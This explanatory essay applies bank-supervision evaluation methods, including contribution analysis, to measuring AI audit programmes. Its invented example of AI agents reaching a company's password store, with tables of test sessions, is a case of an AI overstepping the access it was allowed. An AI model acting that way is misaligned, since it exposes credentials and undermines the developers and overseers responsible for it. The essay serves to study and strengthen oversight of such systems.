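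### What bank supervisors have learned about measuring themselves

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, described measuring supervisors' impact as a relatively new area in which no single method or indicator stood out (*Report on the impact and accountability of banking supervision*, 2015). Ten years later it published a literature review, *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), whose conclusions are the researchers' own.

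Badev and colleagues define effective supervision as promoting the safety of banks and the banking system by assessing risks promptly, identifying material shortcomings and making sure that banks remedy them in time. Supervision fails if any of these steps fails, so they think an evaluation must check whether supervisors understood the problem correctly and whether the bank's repair solved it, as well as whether supervisors completed their planned activities.

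Another reason to prefer outcomes is that modern supervisors adapt their work to each bank's risks, so two good supervisors may do quite different things. Comparing supervisors' activities therefore reveals less than it would if they all followed the same checklist. The same will be true of AI auditors if one developer's main weakness is security and another's is how it tests its models.

In judging bank supervisors, Badev and colleagues concentrate on repaired shortcomings, which supervisors can influence more directly than bank failures. They don't propose judging supervisors by whether banks fail, since so much else affects that. For an AI programme, the equivalent would be verified fixes of serious problems.

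Badev and colleagues also warn that Goodhart's law can affect outcome measures, especially if the figures depend on supervisors' own judgement. For example, if a supervisor assigns the safety grades and its budget depends on those grades improving, it can raise them without inspecting any developer. They see using a varied set of indicators as a practical way to reduce the problem.

#### Four lessons

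For practical advice, the Basel review relies largely on Hilbers and colleagues, who offer supervisors four lessons.

- Set a specific objective and measure it on a small scale. A supervisor can more easily show that extra visits improved one bank's management than that they made the financial system more stable. Over time, a long series of small successes becomes persuasive.
- Explain how the work is supposed to produce the result, and check whether it happened that way.
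- Use several indicators that cover resources, activities and results. If complaints about an insurer rise, it may be treating customers worse, or customers may have become more aware of their rights. Other indicators help to show which.
- Where an experiment is impossible, use other research methods, such as case studies or systematically ruling out other causes. Supervisors can also take a past crisis and simulate what a new policy would have changed.

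To illustrate the first lesson, they imagine a supervisor that wants to stop private investors from buying a dangerously complex product. The supervisor can measure how much money these investors put into it. A fall might only mean that people are investing less in general, so the supervisor should also look at products with similar risks. If investment in those products fell by 30 per cent and investment in the targeted product by 50 per cent, the supervisor could plausibly claim some credit for the difference.

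### Contribution analysis, step by step

The second lesson comes from contribution analysis, which the evaluation specialist John Mayne developed for cases where nobody can run an experiment. It aims to make a reasonable case that a programme contributed to a result. Hilbers and colleagues apply it to supervisors who question a bank's pay policy. The supervisors expect the bank to understand the risks better and change the policy, and they expect this to strengthen its management and make the bank sounder. An evaluator can check each of these assumptions.

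Applied to the invented developer with the password store, the analysis would go like this:

1. **Define the result.** The supervisor wants fewer sessions in which AI agents reach the passwords. "Safer AI" would be too vague to measure.
2. **Draw the chain.** Auditors read the logs and record a finding, the company changes its software, and the agents can no longer reach the passwords. That leaves fewer opportunities for serious harm.
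3. **Write down the assumptions.** Managers must take the finding seriously, the new software must work, and engineers must not copy the passwords somewhere less safe.
4. **List other explanations.** The company may already have planned the change, a break-in at a competitor may have frightened it, or a newer model may have less tendency to open the store.
5. **Collect evidence.** Engineers' dated task lists can show whether they planned the change before the audit. A test by an outsider can show whether the software works.
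6. **Write the account and look for its weakest point.** If the evidence for one link is thin, the supervisor collects more there or claims less.

AI auditors have an advantage over bank supervisors at the fifth step, because they can sometimes rerun the past. Nobody can put a bank back into last year's economy, but a developer can keep copies of its old models and software. The auditors could then test every combination, with results such as these invented ones:

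| Sessions in which agents reached the passwords | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| New model | 19 of 500 | 0 of 500 |

The new model is almost as likely as the old one to open the password store when the software allows it, so the software repair must account for nearly all of the improvement. If the new model had left the passwords alone even with the old software, the repair would have accounted for much less of it.

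By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent after 500 sessions with no failures. That would be 60 failed sessions a day at a company that runs 10,000 a day. Another 2,500 test sessions without a failure would lower that limit to 0.1 per cent. Testers might run those in a few days, but they have no similar way to collect more data on catastrophes.

The main weakness of contribution analysis is that a supervisor can use it to make its own work look better than it was. Someone with no stake in the programme should therefore draw up the list of other explanations. The last link in the causal chain, from fewer exposed passwords to fewer cases of serious harm, will also rest mostly on reasoning. The method can show that a programme probably helped, but not how many catastrophes it prevented.

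### A scorecard for two programmes

Suppose that two audit programmes are each responsible for ten frontier AI developers. In each programme, the supervisor has also planted ten problems at the developers being audited. After a year, they report these results:

| | Programme A | Programme B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits completed | 10 | 4 | A |
| Findings | 60 | 24 | A |
| Findings closed | 54 (90%) | 15 (62.5%) | A |
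| Coverage of developers | 100% | 40% | A |
| Serious problems found | 3 | 9 | B |
| Serious problems with a verified fix | 1 of 3 | 6 of 9 | B |
| Planted problems detected | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | B |

Programmes A and B both made six findings per audit, so A has more findings only because it did more than twice as many audits. Only 5 per cent of A's findings were serious, compared with 37.5 per cent of B's. A legislator who saw only the first three rows would probably still give A more money, because it completed more audits and closed more than three times as many findings.

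The programmes might have cost about the same. By Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, ten limited (AAL-1) audits cost $3 million to $6 million, and four deeper (AAL-2) audits cost at least $4 million.

Programme A's auditors missed eight of the ten planted problems, so they probably missed many real ones too, though A could also have found fewer serious problems because its developers are safer. The result favours B, but ten planted problems per programme are too few to settle the matter. If the two groups of auditors were equally good and found nine of the twenty planted problems between them, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time.

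#### How much danger did each remove?

If auditors detect real serious problems at the same rate as planted ones, programme A's three findings imply about 15 serious problems across its ten developers. One of these, or 7 per cent, has a verified fix. Programme B's nine findings imply about 13 serious problems at the four developers it audited. If its other six developers have serious problems at the same rate, there are about 32 across all ten, and six of these, or 19 per cent, have verified fixes.

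These estimates are rough. Allowing for luck in the planted problems alone, A's share could be from about 2 to 17 per cent, and B's from about 11 to 24 per cent. B's share also depends on how many serious problems there are at the developers it didn't audit. If B audited the four most dangerous developers, its true share is higher than 19 per cent. On the central estimates, B's share would fall to A's only if each developer it skipped had about four times as many serious problems as each one it audited.

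#### Why one overall score would not help

Combining the rows into a single score would make the choice between A and B look easier than it is, because the result depends largely on which measures the score's designer includes. Averaging coverage, the share of findings closed and the share of planted problems detected gives A 70 points and B 57.5. Replacing the share of findings closed with the share of serious problems that have a verified fix gives A 51 and B 59.

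The separate rows are more useful because they show where each programme fails, which is why Hilbers and colleagues want indicators for every stage. Programme A reaches every developer, but its auditors overlook too much, and more audits of the same kind would do little to fix that. Its supervisor should pay for deeper audits and have outsiders test the repairs, even if that means completing fewer audits next year.

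B's auditors do good work, but its coverage is a weakness because six of its ten developers have not been examined. Good audits of the other four would not make a catastrophe at one of these six any less serious. The six may also feel little pressure to look for problems themselves.

If B chose four developers at random each year, each would have a 22 per cent chance of going three years without an audit. A fixed rota would cover all ten in that time, but developers would know when they were safe from an audit. B could instead draw three developers each year from those it has never audited and one from those it has already audited. It would then reach all ten by the end of the third year, and a developer that had just been audited could still be chosen again.
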